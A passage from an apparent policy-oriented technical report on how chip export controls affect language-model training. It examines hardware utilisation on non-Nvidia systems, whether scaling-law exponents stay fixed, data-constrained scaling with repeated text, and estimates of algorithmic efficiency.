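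Software written for Nvidia servers often runs badly on other machines, but developers can recover much of the loss by arranging the work to suit the connections between processors. Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips, has about a third of the bandwidth of Nvidia A100 servers between its closest processors and half their bandwidth between servers. Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, kept the most frequent data exchanges between the two halves of a single AMD chip and the next most frequent within a server. This trained a model with 20 billion parameters at 1.71 times the throughput of ZeRO++, an existing method for reducing traffic between servers.

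The MT-3000, a processor for large supercomputers, is a harder case because each of its compute clusters performs at most 8.1 trillion operations per second and has 20 gigabytes of usable memory and links of only 3.7 GB/s to other clusters. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move communication and other housekeeping into gaps in the training schedule. Training ran up to 1.35 times as fast as with methods adapted from Nvidia-style systems. Over about 1 billion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.081% of the loss in a run on the ordinary schedule.

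With 1,024 clusters, Lu and colleagues processed about 112,800 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters. By the 6ND shortcut, that is 57% of the clusters' rated speed, compared with 35% for DeepSeek. Yet together the clusters trained only as fast as about 14 of DeepSeek's H800s. Utilisation depends on the balance between link speed and arithmetic speed, and both are slow in these clusters.

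Memory limits can also slow training. *HyperOffload* (2026) describes a system that keeps data outside the chips' own memory until the chips need it. In a small test with DeepSeek-V3, this cut training time by 2% to 12.3%, depending on the speed of the connection to the outside memory.

Huawei's chips matter most for forecasts about China, and the evidence on them is the thinnest. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with 3,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 540 GB/s of link bandwidth. By these ratings, the chip has about three quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed, almost the same memory bandwidth and 60% of the link bandwidth. DeepSeek's tests put its performance at about 60% of an H100's. Blablová and Rahman apply that 60% to the H100's rated speed and get 593 trillion operations per second. But they also cite tests in which the H100 reached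 only 700 to 750 trillion, and 60% of that would be 420 to 450 trillion.

A result for one chip is weak evidence of how well thousands work together. Blablová and Rahman describe utilisation in large Huawei clusters as historically poor, without giving a figure, and call Huawei's software bug-prone and poorly documented. As of July 2025, Huawei's disclosed training runs used several thousand chips, far fewer than the largest runs elsewhere. Software can improve much faster than hardware, so these results may already understate what Huawei's systems can do.

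### Which limits engineering can relax

Once a developer has bought the hardware, link bandwidth, chip memory and arithmetic speed are physical limits. Even in favourable tests, the H100 reaches only about three quarters of its rated arithmetic speed. Engineers can still change how often chips exchange data, how many bits they send, which links they use and whether they keep computing during the exchange.

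This limits what better engineering can achieve. A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 39% utilisation performs about 385 trillion operations per second on an H100. Raising that to the 750 trillion reached in the best tests would give 1.9 times as much compute. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could at most double that. Both gains together, which no developer is likely to achieve in full, would not make up for a tenfold cut in chips.

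Chip controls can change utilisation because they can alter the balance between a chip's arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of its links to other chips. They also change how much effort developers put into saving compute. A company that can easily buy more chips may find that cheaper than spending months improving its training software. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, so it had more reason to do that work.

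A forecaster who assumes that other chips reach the H100's utilisation may overestimate or underestimate training compute, depending on which export rule applies. For the H800, the assumption probably gives an overestimate, unless the developer has redesigned its software as DeepSeek did. For the H20, it is likely to give an underestimate, because the chip's arithmetic units seldom have to wait for data. For Huawei clusters, it probably gives an overestimate, because both the software and the links between chips reduce utilisation.

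These errors also affect comparisons between countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that US controls created a 23.6-fold gap in rated performance between restricted and permitted chips, which a proposed policy change would reduce to 3.54-fold. If the permitted chips ran at 60% utilisation and the restricted ones at 40%, the 23.6-fold gap would be about 16-fold in training.

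## Checking whether loss-scaling exponents stay fixed

After estimating how much compute a restricted developer can still use for training, a forecaster can use the scaling law to predict the resulting loss. The prediction depends mostly on the law's exponents, which determine how much the loss rises for each tenfold cut in compute. If a restriction changed the exponents, forecasts based on earlier measurements would be wrong even for developers who kept training the same kind of model.

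### From the loss formula to a compute exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has one exponent for parameters, α, and another for data, β. A cap on compute limits both together, because C ≈ 6ND. To find a single exponent for compute, suppose that a developer always divides its budget between parameters and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives this condition:

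α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter penalty and the data penalty therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so N^α and D^β must grow at the same rate. Since the product ND grows in line with C, N has to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula gives the reducible loss:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

For α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ is about 0.154. A tenfold cut in compute then raises the reducible loss by 42%.

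The compute exponent is always smaller than α and β because the developer has to spread extra compute over both parameters and data. If α and β are equal, the compute exponent is half their value. A paper that reports an exponent for model size can therefore appear to show much steeper scaling than one that reports an exponent for compute, even when their results agree.

The derivation also assumes that developers choose the best split. Under the 2020 advice to favour larger models, D grows only as C^0.27, so the data penalty shrinks only as C^(−0.076) and makes up most of the reducible loss at large budgets. A developer who followed that advice for long enough would see an exponent about half of 0.154, even though α and β had not changed.

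### Why 0.05 and 0.15 can describe similar curves

Many papers report a compute exponent near 0.05, about a third of Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) surveys these estimates and traces most of the difference to how they treat the irreducible loss, E. The papers with values near 0.05 mostly fit a power law to the total loss, with no E term, while Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent applies only to the part of the loss above E.

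The effect is easy to reproduce from the Chinchilla formula. These are its predictions for a developer who always chooses the best split:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Exponent of total loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.85 | 3.54 | 0.080 |
| 10^19 | 1.30 | 2.99 | 0.067 |
| 10^20 | 0.91 | 2.60 | 0.054 |
| 10^21 | 0.64 | 2.33 | 0.042 |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 0.032 |

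The reducible loss falls by 30% at every step, but the total loss falls by a smaller percentage each time because the irreducible loss, E, makes up a growing share of it. A pure power law fitted to the five total losses has an exponent of 0.054 and stays within 3% of all of them, so either formula is usable over this range. Beyond that range, at 10^24 FLOP, the pure power law predicts a loss of 1.62, which is impossible if E is 1.69, while the full formula predicts 1.91. This difference matters more for forecasts of growth than for forecasts of a cut, since a cut usually moves a developer back to levels of compute where measurements exist.

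Real data behave the same way. Using points from OpenAI's published graph of GPT-4's scaling, Ferbach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.067 without an irreducible term and 0.120 with one. Their own runs gave 0.048 and 0.074. The one exception in their survey is a set of models called Gemstones, listed at 0.052 with an irreducible term. Several of the survey's values, including the one for Gemstones, come from points read off graphs, so small differences between them mean little.

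### Checks to make before comparing exponents

Even when a fit includes E, the exponent depends on how large E is. When Ferbach and colleagues changed only the upper limit they allowed for E, the exponent for the same runs moved from 0.048 to 0.074. They also tried a formula with two power laws, a steep one that dominates at small scale and a gradual one that dominates at large scale. It fitted better, with exponents of about 0.21 and 0.03, and E dropped from about 1.05 to 0.11. A forecaster who compares two exponents should therefore at least make sure that both fits use the same formula and the same E.

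The exponent also depends on how parameters are counted. Some researchers leave out embeddings, the weights that convert tokens into the numbers a model works with and back again. Embeddings make up 85% of the smallest model in Ferbach and colleagues' series but 10% of the largest, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Counting them multiplies the estimated compute by 6.5 for the smallest model and 1.1 for the largest. The same improvement in loss then appears to take a smaller increase in compute, so the exponent rises from 0.065 to 0.074.

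A poorly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can flatten the curve. The best rate for AdamW, the standard optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), falls roughly with the square root of model size. A rate tuned on the smallest model in the series would be about 20 times too high for the largest. Ferbach and colleagues measured how quickly loss rises as the rate moves away from its best value. If that relation held for an error this large, the mistake would add about 0.17 to the largest model's loss and lower a pure power-law exponent by about 0.008. Ordinary tuning errors have much less effect. A rate that is 50% off raises the loss about as much as losing 3% of the compute.

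Finally, the runs need to cover the same range of compute. In the table above, the same formula gives local exponents from 0.080 to 0.032, so a team that trains only small models will find steeper scaling than a team that trains large ones. Exponents from separate papers can't reliably show a difference of 0.01. To measure a difference that small, one team has to train both kinds of model on the same data, tune them equally well and fit their losses in the same way.

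### The case for fixed exponents

The idea that exponents are hard to change is older than today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) among the studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. On this view, a better method lowers the coefficient, so it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

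Recent language-model results mostly fit this pattern. In the 2026 survey, pure power-law exponents run from 0.048 to 0.056 for most models, across different datasets and several years of changes in method. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because curves with a similar E will produce similar exponents over similar ranges. Ferbach and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence because they trained every model under one protocol. They tested five optimisers and got single power-law exponents between 0.073 and 0.077. In the two-part fit, the exponent for large scale was 0.029 or 0.030 for all five, although AdamW needed up to 40% more compute than the best optimiser to reach the same loss.

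However, that 40% advantage grew with model size, which should not happen if the exponents are identical. The runs cover a 3,300-fold range of compute. Even if the advantage had grown from nothing to 40% over that range, exponents of 0.048 and 0.050 would explain it. The fits are not precise enough to rule out a difference that small.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes a related result by Volkova and colleagues, who kept the exponents measured with AdamW, fitted only an efficiency factor for each of the other optimisers, and got more stable forecasts. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it is weak evidence that the exponents are equal, because a fit with fewer free parameters is usually more stable anyway.

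In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose reasons why the exponents should be fixed. They divide the reducible loss into parts due to limited training, limited width and limited depth, each with its own mechanism.

The training part of the loss comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident of the right token, improving the probability takes larger and larger changes in its scores, and the gradients shrink. Liu and Gore found that this part of the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as long. Training time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. It grows roughly in proportion to D as long as each step uses new text, which gives a data exponent of 1/3.

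Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token. Models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap and interfere. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the part of the loss caused by this interference.

Depth is the number of layers, ℓ. Liu and Gore argue that most layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly cancel, as in averaging repeated measurements, which gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ. Measurements on language models favour this explanation over one in which layers act as successive steps along a smooth path, which would make the error fall as 1/ℓ³.

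A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N grows as m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−1/3). If α and β both equal 1/3, the compute exponent is 1/6, or about 0.167, close to the 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. Data and architecture then affect only the coefficients.

Liu and Gore checked the theory against three families of models: Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because Pythia covers few sizes. They left out the smallest Pythia models and the Chinchilla runs with too little data, arguing that the law holds only for large, well-trained models. These exclusions are reasonable, but they make the law easier to confirm. For Chinchilla, the original data exponent was 0.28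 and a later replication found 0.37. Liu and Gore read both as close to 1/3, but values this far apart are a weak test of the theory. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more work.

The main rival theory derives the exponents from patterns in the data. If a model learns common features of language before rarer ones, its loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the features' frequencies drop. One version of this theory uses the statistics of language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore accept that this matches early training but say that loss later falls more steeply. If the exponents come from the data, a rule that changes which text developers can use, such as a copyright rule, might change them, whereas under Liu and Gore's theory it would change only the coefficients and E.

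### Architectures and optimisers that change the slope

The clearest exception in language modelling comes from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

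A fixed exponent would have kept that ratio constant. If the Transformer's exponent was 0.154, the improvement from 3.4 to 2.5 took 7.4 times more compute. The LSTM would then have needed 27 times more for the same improvement, which implies an exponent of about 0.093. The gap also accounts for much of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of historical efficiency gains.

The models had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the result to large models means extrapolating a long way. The result also concerns a change that language-model developers made years ago. In the same experiments, a modern Transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly identical exponents, and switching between two common optimisers, Adam and SGD, did not visibly change the slope. The study therefore supports fixed exponents among Transformers, but it also shows that a different architecture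 can change the exponent.

Wang reports a possible exception among modern designs. A mixture-of-experts Transformer that ran its middle layers twice had a steeper compute curve than a model without the loop, with parameter count and compute per token closely matched. Liu and Gore expect looping to change only the coefficients. But the two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the loop may not be the cause.

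The largest reported effect of optimisers on the exponent comes from a much simpler setting. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) used random-feature regression, in which the inner weights are fixed at random values and training adjusts only the output weights. They gave the input data a few directions with high variance and many with low variance. Ordinary gradient descent learns the high-variance directions faster, whereas a preconditioned method rescales its steps to learn all directions at similar speeds. With data meant to resemble natural language, the exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent and about 0.31 for the full natural gradient, which is a strongly preconditioned method.

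This comparison exaggerates what a language-model developer could gain. Developers don't use plain gradient descent, and the experiment's stand-in for AdamW reached an exponent of 0.16. Gradient descent also stopped after 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient solved the regression directly. With enough steps, gradient descent would reach practically the same solution, so the gap partly reflects unfinished training. The exponents are for model size, and the advantage would be smaller if measured against compute, because the compute needed for a direct solution grows faster with model size than the compute needed for a fixed number of gradient steps.

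Tests on language models have not found such an effect. If Muon, an optimiser that rescales its steps in a similar way, had a steeper slope, its advantage over AdamW would keep growing with scale. Ramani and Jain cite one study in which the advantage stayed at about 1.4-fold with careful tuning and another in which it shrank to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. They leave open whether their own result carries over to language models.

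The choice of optimiser also made a large difference to how a quantity other than loss scaled. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, widened part of a small Transformer and measured how many independent directions its internal representations of rare tokens substantially used. This number grew with width with an exponent of 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon. Models can differ in this way and still have nearly the same loss, so these figures are not evidence that the loss exponent changes.

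The strongest evidence that exponents vary comes from physics. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. If the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Some architectures have this symmetry built in, while others have to learn it from examples.

| Architecture | α | β | αβ/(α+β), from their fit | Compute exponent measured directly |
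|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Simple vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.195 | 0.173 |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| High-order symmetry | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.392 | 0.403 |

The formula for γ predicts the measured compute exponents well, and the exponents differ between networks by far more than fitting error could explain. A tenfold cut in compute would raise the error by 39% for the network without symmetry and by 150% for the one with high-order symmetry. Steeper scaling therefore means that a cut raises error by a larger proportion, even for a developer whose models are better at every compute budget.

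Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried teaching the symmetry through training, by penalizing the network for treating rotated copies of a molecule inconsistently. The compute exponent did not change, and the extra copies made training take six times as much compute. In this task, the exponent improved only when the symmetry was built into the architecture. Language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation, so for language models the result mainly shows that an architecture can change the exponent, and gives no reason to expect a change of similar size.

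### What a small change in the exponent is worth

Suppose a new method raises the exponent from 0.050 to 0.055, and the old and new curves cross at some level of compute. Four orders of magnitude above the crossing point, the old method has lowered the loss by a factor of 10^(0.050 × 4), or 10^0.2. The new method achieves the same reduction with 10^(0.2/0.055), or 10^3.64, times the compute at the crossing. The old method therefore needs 10^0.36, or about 2.3, times as much compute as the new one.

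The saving is 1.2-fold one order of magnitude above the crossing point and 3.5-fold six orders of magnitude above it. The new method is worse below the crossing point, so a developer limited to small experiments might reject a method that would work better at full scale.

A change of this size is realistic. The 2026 survey lists exponents of 0.051 for a standard way of setting up a network's weights and learning rates and 0.056 for a newer one called CompleteP. A mistuned learning rate or a different parameter count can cause errors larger than this difference, so researchers could easily miss a real change or mistake an error for one.

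A steeper exponent can also look like an effect of compute on research. The new method's efficiency relative to the old one, g, grows as C^0.1, because 0.055/0.050 is 1.1. This makes e equal to +0.1 in the earlier notation, even if the extra compute has not helped anyone discover anything. A tenfold cut in compute then has the same effect as a 12.6-fold cut would have under the old method.

### What a restriction could change

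A cap on chips does not change the statistics of language, the softmax function or the way overlapping features interfere. Neither theory implies that the exponents would change as long as developers keep training Transformers on similar text, and the experiments on language models are consistent with that. It is therefore reasonable to start forecasting the effect of chip controls with α and β fixed. The coefficients should be re-estimated, because they depend on optimisers, data and design details that developers are likely to change when compute is scarce.

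Scarcity could still affect the exponents by changing which architectures developers choose. DeepSeek limited which experts could work on a token because of its slow links, and a tighter restriction might push developers further from standard designs. Changes in a Transformer's proportions probably matter little. Liu and Gore put the best ratio of width to depth for Chinchilla at about 64 and find that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss. Given the LSTM result, a move away from Transformers would matter more, and a forecaster would need new measurements for whatever replaced them.

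The observed slope can also change while α and β stay the same. If limited memory keeps N fixed, extra compute reduces only the data penalty, so the developer's returns will diminish sooner than γ implies. A forecaster who sees a flatter curve after a restriction should therefore check how developers have divided their compute between parameters and data before concluding that the exponents have changed.

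Uncertainty about the exponent has a limited effect on the forecast for a moderate cut in compute. Combining the two published data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, with an α of 1/3 gives compute exponents of 0.152 and 0.175. A tenfold cut from Chinchilla's level would then raise the reducible loss from 0.24 to between 0.34 and 0.36. The difference between those two forecasts is about as large as the effect of switching to an optimiser that makes training 40% more compute-efficient.

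## Accounting for limited and repeated training data

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that each of the D tokens a model processes is new. A developer that runs out of suitable text can raise D only by reusing text. A forecast for such a developer needs both U, the number of unique tokens, and R, the number of complete passes, or epochs, over them. The tokens processed are then D = U × R, and training compute is about 6NUR.

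*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and compute for pre-training grows fourfold. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 1 trillion unique tokens are enough for the most compute-efficient single-pass run at budgets up to about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and 15 trillion are enough up to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Above those budgets, the developer has to repeat text or accept a less efficient split between parameters and data.

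### The 2023 formula for repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), whose study first appeared in 2023, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. At a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. Further passes helped less and less. They described this with a formula for effective tokens, the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

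D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

The fitted constant R* is about 15.4, so repeats can never be worth more than about 15.4 times the original text, however many passes the developer makes. The table applies the formula to 1 trillion unique tokens and uses Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients to find the data penalty.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data penalty | Data penalty if all the text were new |
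|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 0.124 | 0.122 |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 0.084 | 0.064 |

Four passes cost almost nothing compared with new text. At 40 passes, more than 60% of the processing is wasted.

### When more passes raise the loss

In this formula, an extra pass over the data may not help, but it never makes the model worse. Real models can overfit, meaning they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting its formula.

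To isolate the problem, Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss of a model with 300 million parameters. Larger models did not solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team tuned the number of passes for each.

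The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that discourages memorising by shrinking the model's weights slightly at every training step. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. The second remedy was to train a group of models, called an ensemble, separately on the same text and average their predictions.

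| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Best data efficiency measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

Data efficiency is how many times more unique text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. The limits assume infinitely large models and ensembles, so the measured figures are safer to use. They come from a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models. The lower loss also came with better results on three simple benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best model trained with ordinary settings by about 9% on average.

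These gains take a great deal of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training on 200 million tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or 11,000 times less. Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble of eight smaller models into one and kept 83% of its advantage. The resulting model takes little compute to run but still takes a great deal to train.

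Baron, Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern with 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026). An earlier method with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP, and got worse with more compute. Adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to each run's size, and adding ensembles, lowered the loss to 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. Without ensembles, the loss eventually rose even with the adjusted settings.

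### What the 2026 laws add

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the idea of effective tokens but lets the ceiling R* vary. It distinguishes three situations for a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound while further passes over the same text, or paraphrases of it, still lower the loss. It is data-bound when only new text would lower the loss, and model-bound when only a larger model would.

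The names can mislead a policy forecaster because they describe a single model size, and a developer can choose another. A developer gets out of the model-bound situation by training a larger model, which takes more compute. A developer whose current model is data-bound may still gain from a larger model or an ensemble. A cap on compute can therefore matter in all three situations.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added a penalty for overfitting to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In its simplest form:

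L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Each repeat lowers the third term and raises the fourth. The fourth term grows faster with larger models and smaller datasets, so beyond some budget a developer does better with a larger model and fewer passes. The 2023 study favoured smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the 2023 study's use of coefficients from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Those coefficients explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's single-pass results, while coefficients fitted to the study's own runs explained 99%. With the refitted coefficients, the two analyses agreed.

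Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured how much repetition hurts a model by comparing it with a matching model trained on new text. The harm depended almost entirely on (R − 1) × N/U, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With unique text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4.

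| Law | Can more passes raise the loss? | How model size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | No | Parameters beyond what the data can support add less and less |
| Qin and colleagues | No | At a given ratio of text to parameters, repeats are worth less to larger models |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Yes | Larger models overfit after fewer passes |
| Chai and Xiong | Yes | Larger models overfit sooner only if unique text does not grow with them |
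| Baron and colleagues | Yes, but ensembles offset it | As in Lovelace and colleagues' law |

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned the number of passes over the data for every model and studied only how the best loss depends on model size (N) and the amount of unique data (U). Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds separate penalties for parameters and data, so a shortage of text should raise every model's loss by the same amount. Across 20 combinations of model size and dataset, the shortage raised the loss of larger models more. A formula that links the two penalties cut the typical error from 0.027 to 0.008 and also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better.

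The sharpest remaining disagreement is about R*. Qin and colleagues' fitted values, extrapolated to 1 trillion unique tokens, put the ceiling near 0.6, compared with 15.4 in the 2023 formula. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters and their largest dataset had 30 billion unique tokens. In Muennighoff and colleagues' larger runs, four passes worked nearly as well as new text, which is evidence against such a low ceiling. Chai and Xiong also found that estimating the value of repeats from a fitted law, as Qin and colleagues did, turns small errors in the fit into large errors in the value. A ceiling of 15.4 is the better starting point, but 0.6 is worth testing as a pessimistic case.

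### What a cap costs a developer short of text

If extra compute mostly goes to repeating data, losing some of that compute should do less harm than a single-pass law predicts. The 2023 formula for repeated data, combined with Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients, gives the size of this effect. The example here assumes a developer that has 1 trillion unique tokens and always chooses the best combination of model size and number of passes over the data.

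| Tenfold cut in compute (FLOP) | Best number of passes, before and after | Rise in loss with unlimited new text | Rise in loss with 1 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^24 | about 10, then 3 or 4 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| 10^26 to 10^25 | about 20, then 10 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 10^27 to 10^26 | about 33, then 20 | 0.032 | 0.021 |

The single-pass forecast is only about 10% too high for the first developer, even though that developer starts with more than 100 times the compute at which its text runs out. In the last row, the forecast is about 50% too high. If the ceiling were 0.6 instead of 15.4, the first cut would raise the loss by 0.040, and the single-pass forecast would be more than 50% too high.

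The training method can matter more than either figure. Lovelace and colleagues trained the best combination of size and passes for several budgets on 250 million unique tokens, once with ordinary weight decay and once with ten times as much. These are their results, converted from perplexity to loss:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with ordinary weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
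| 3 × 10^18 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 10^19 | 3.14 | 3.01 |

Cutting the compute budget from the highest level to the lowest raises the loss by 0.01 with ordinary weight decay and by 0.12 with strong weight decay. A developer using strong weight decay is therefore set back far more by the same restriction, although its model still ends up slightly better. A forecaster who measured the value of compute before developers had learned to regularise properly would conclude that a cap has little effect. That would be wrong as soon as methods improved, even if the cap and the stock of text stayed the same.

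A developer short of compute may never reach this point. Suppose it has 15 trillion unique tokens and a restriction cuts its budget from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best run uses 9.8 trillion tokens before the cut and 2.8 trillion after it. Neither run needs a second pass, so the single-pass law applies to both. Ensembles need even larger budgets to be worthwhile. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb puts the threshold at 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 1 trillion unique tokens, that is about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, but this is only a rough indication because the rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens.

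A developer with plenty of web pages may still run short of a particular kind of text, such as computer code. Chai and Xiong trained small models on seven sources separately and found that the more predictable sources tolerated less repetition. After 16 passes, the loss on code had risen well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all.

### Filtering and synthetic text under a restriction

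Better text raises method efficiency, g, because a model trained on it reaches the same loss with fewer operations. But selecting or writing that text also takes compute, and a restriction affects selection and writing differently.

Filtering suits a developer that has more text than it can process. Suppose the developer with 15 trillion tokens keeps only the best twentieth, or 0.75 trillion. Before the cut in compute, it would need 13 passes over this text, for a total of 9.8 trillion tokens, which are equivalent to 7 trillion effective tokens under the 2023 formula. The selected text would have to be about 40% more useful per token to make up the difference. After the cut in compute, the developer would need fewer than four passes, and an improvement of about 6% would be enough. A restriction on compute therefore gives developers a reason to filter more strictly.

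The compute needed for filtering limits its use. Grading all 15 trillion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is 0.6% of the larger training compute budget but 6% of the smaller one, because the cut does not reduce the amount of text to grade. A developer can use a smaller grading model to reduce this compute, or spread it over several training runs.

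Synthetic text is harder to justify when compute is scarce. Qin and colleagues paraphrased their training documents with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but left the compute this took out of their figures. Generating one token with that model takes about 3.4 billion operations, while training a 50-million-parameter model on it takes 0.3 billion. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, paraphrasing clearly beat repetition only for models below about 50 million parameters, where generating the paraphrases takes more than ten times as much compute as training on them. Paraphrasing would be more worthwhile if many models were trained on the same paraphrases. Text from a stronger model can also pass on some of that model's capability, which is a separate source of gains.

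Other ways of getting more from each token also take more compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models on a second copy of each passage with some of the words hidden, and estimated that this was as useful as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The second copy roughly doubles the compute for each training step. The method may be worthwhile for a developer with spare chips and little text, but one that has lost most of its chips would usually do better to train on new text.

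*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) calculates the best mix of model size, unique text and passes over that text for a fixed total budget, as text becomes more expensive relative to compute. When the relative price of text rose a thousandfold, from that of web pages to that of expert-written material, the best number of passes rose from about 3 to 1,250. The paper's overfitting constants are illustrative, so only the direction of this change is informative. A restriction that made compute more expensive would push developers towards more unique text and fewer passes, while a copyright rule that made text more expensive would push them towards repetition and regularisation.

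## Estimating algorithmic efficiency and how scarcity changes it

Developers have raised method efficiency, g, by using better training text, new architectures, better optimisers and better ways of dividing compute between parameters and data. Forecasting the effect of a restriction requires knowing how much compute these improvements saved and whether a developer with fewer chips would keep finding new ones as quickly.

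### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure the efficiency of a new method by how much compute it saves. If the old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one takes 2 × 10^19, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of scale, f(C), where the new method takes C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method at C FLOP. If f(C) is the same at every scale, one multiplier describes the improvement. If f(C) grows with C, the multiplier depends on the scale at which researchers measure it. A method might have a gain of 5 in small runs and 50 in large ones. If a restriction confined a developer to small runs, the developer would get only the gain of 5, and a forecaster who used 50 would overestimate the developer's efficiency tenfold.

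The estimated growth in efficiency also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

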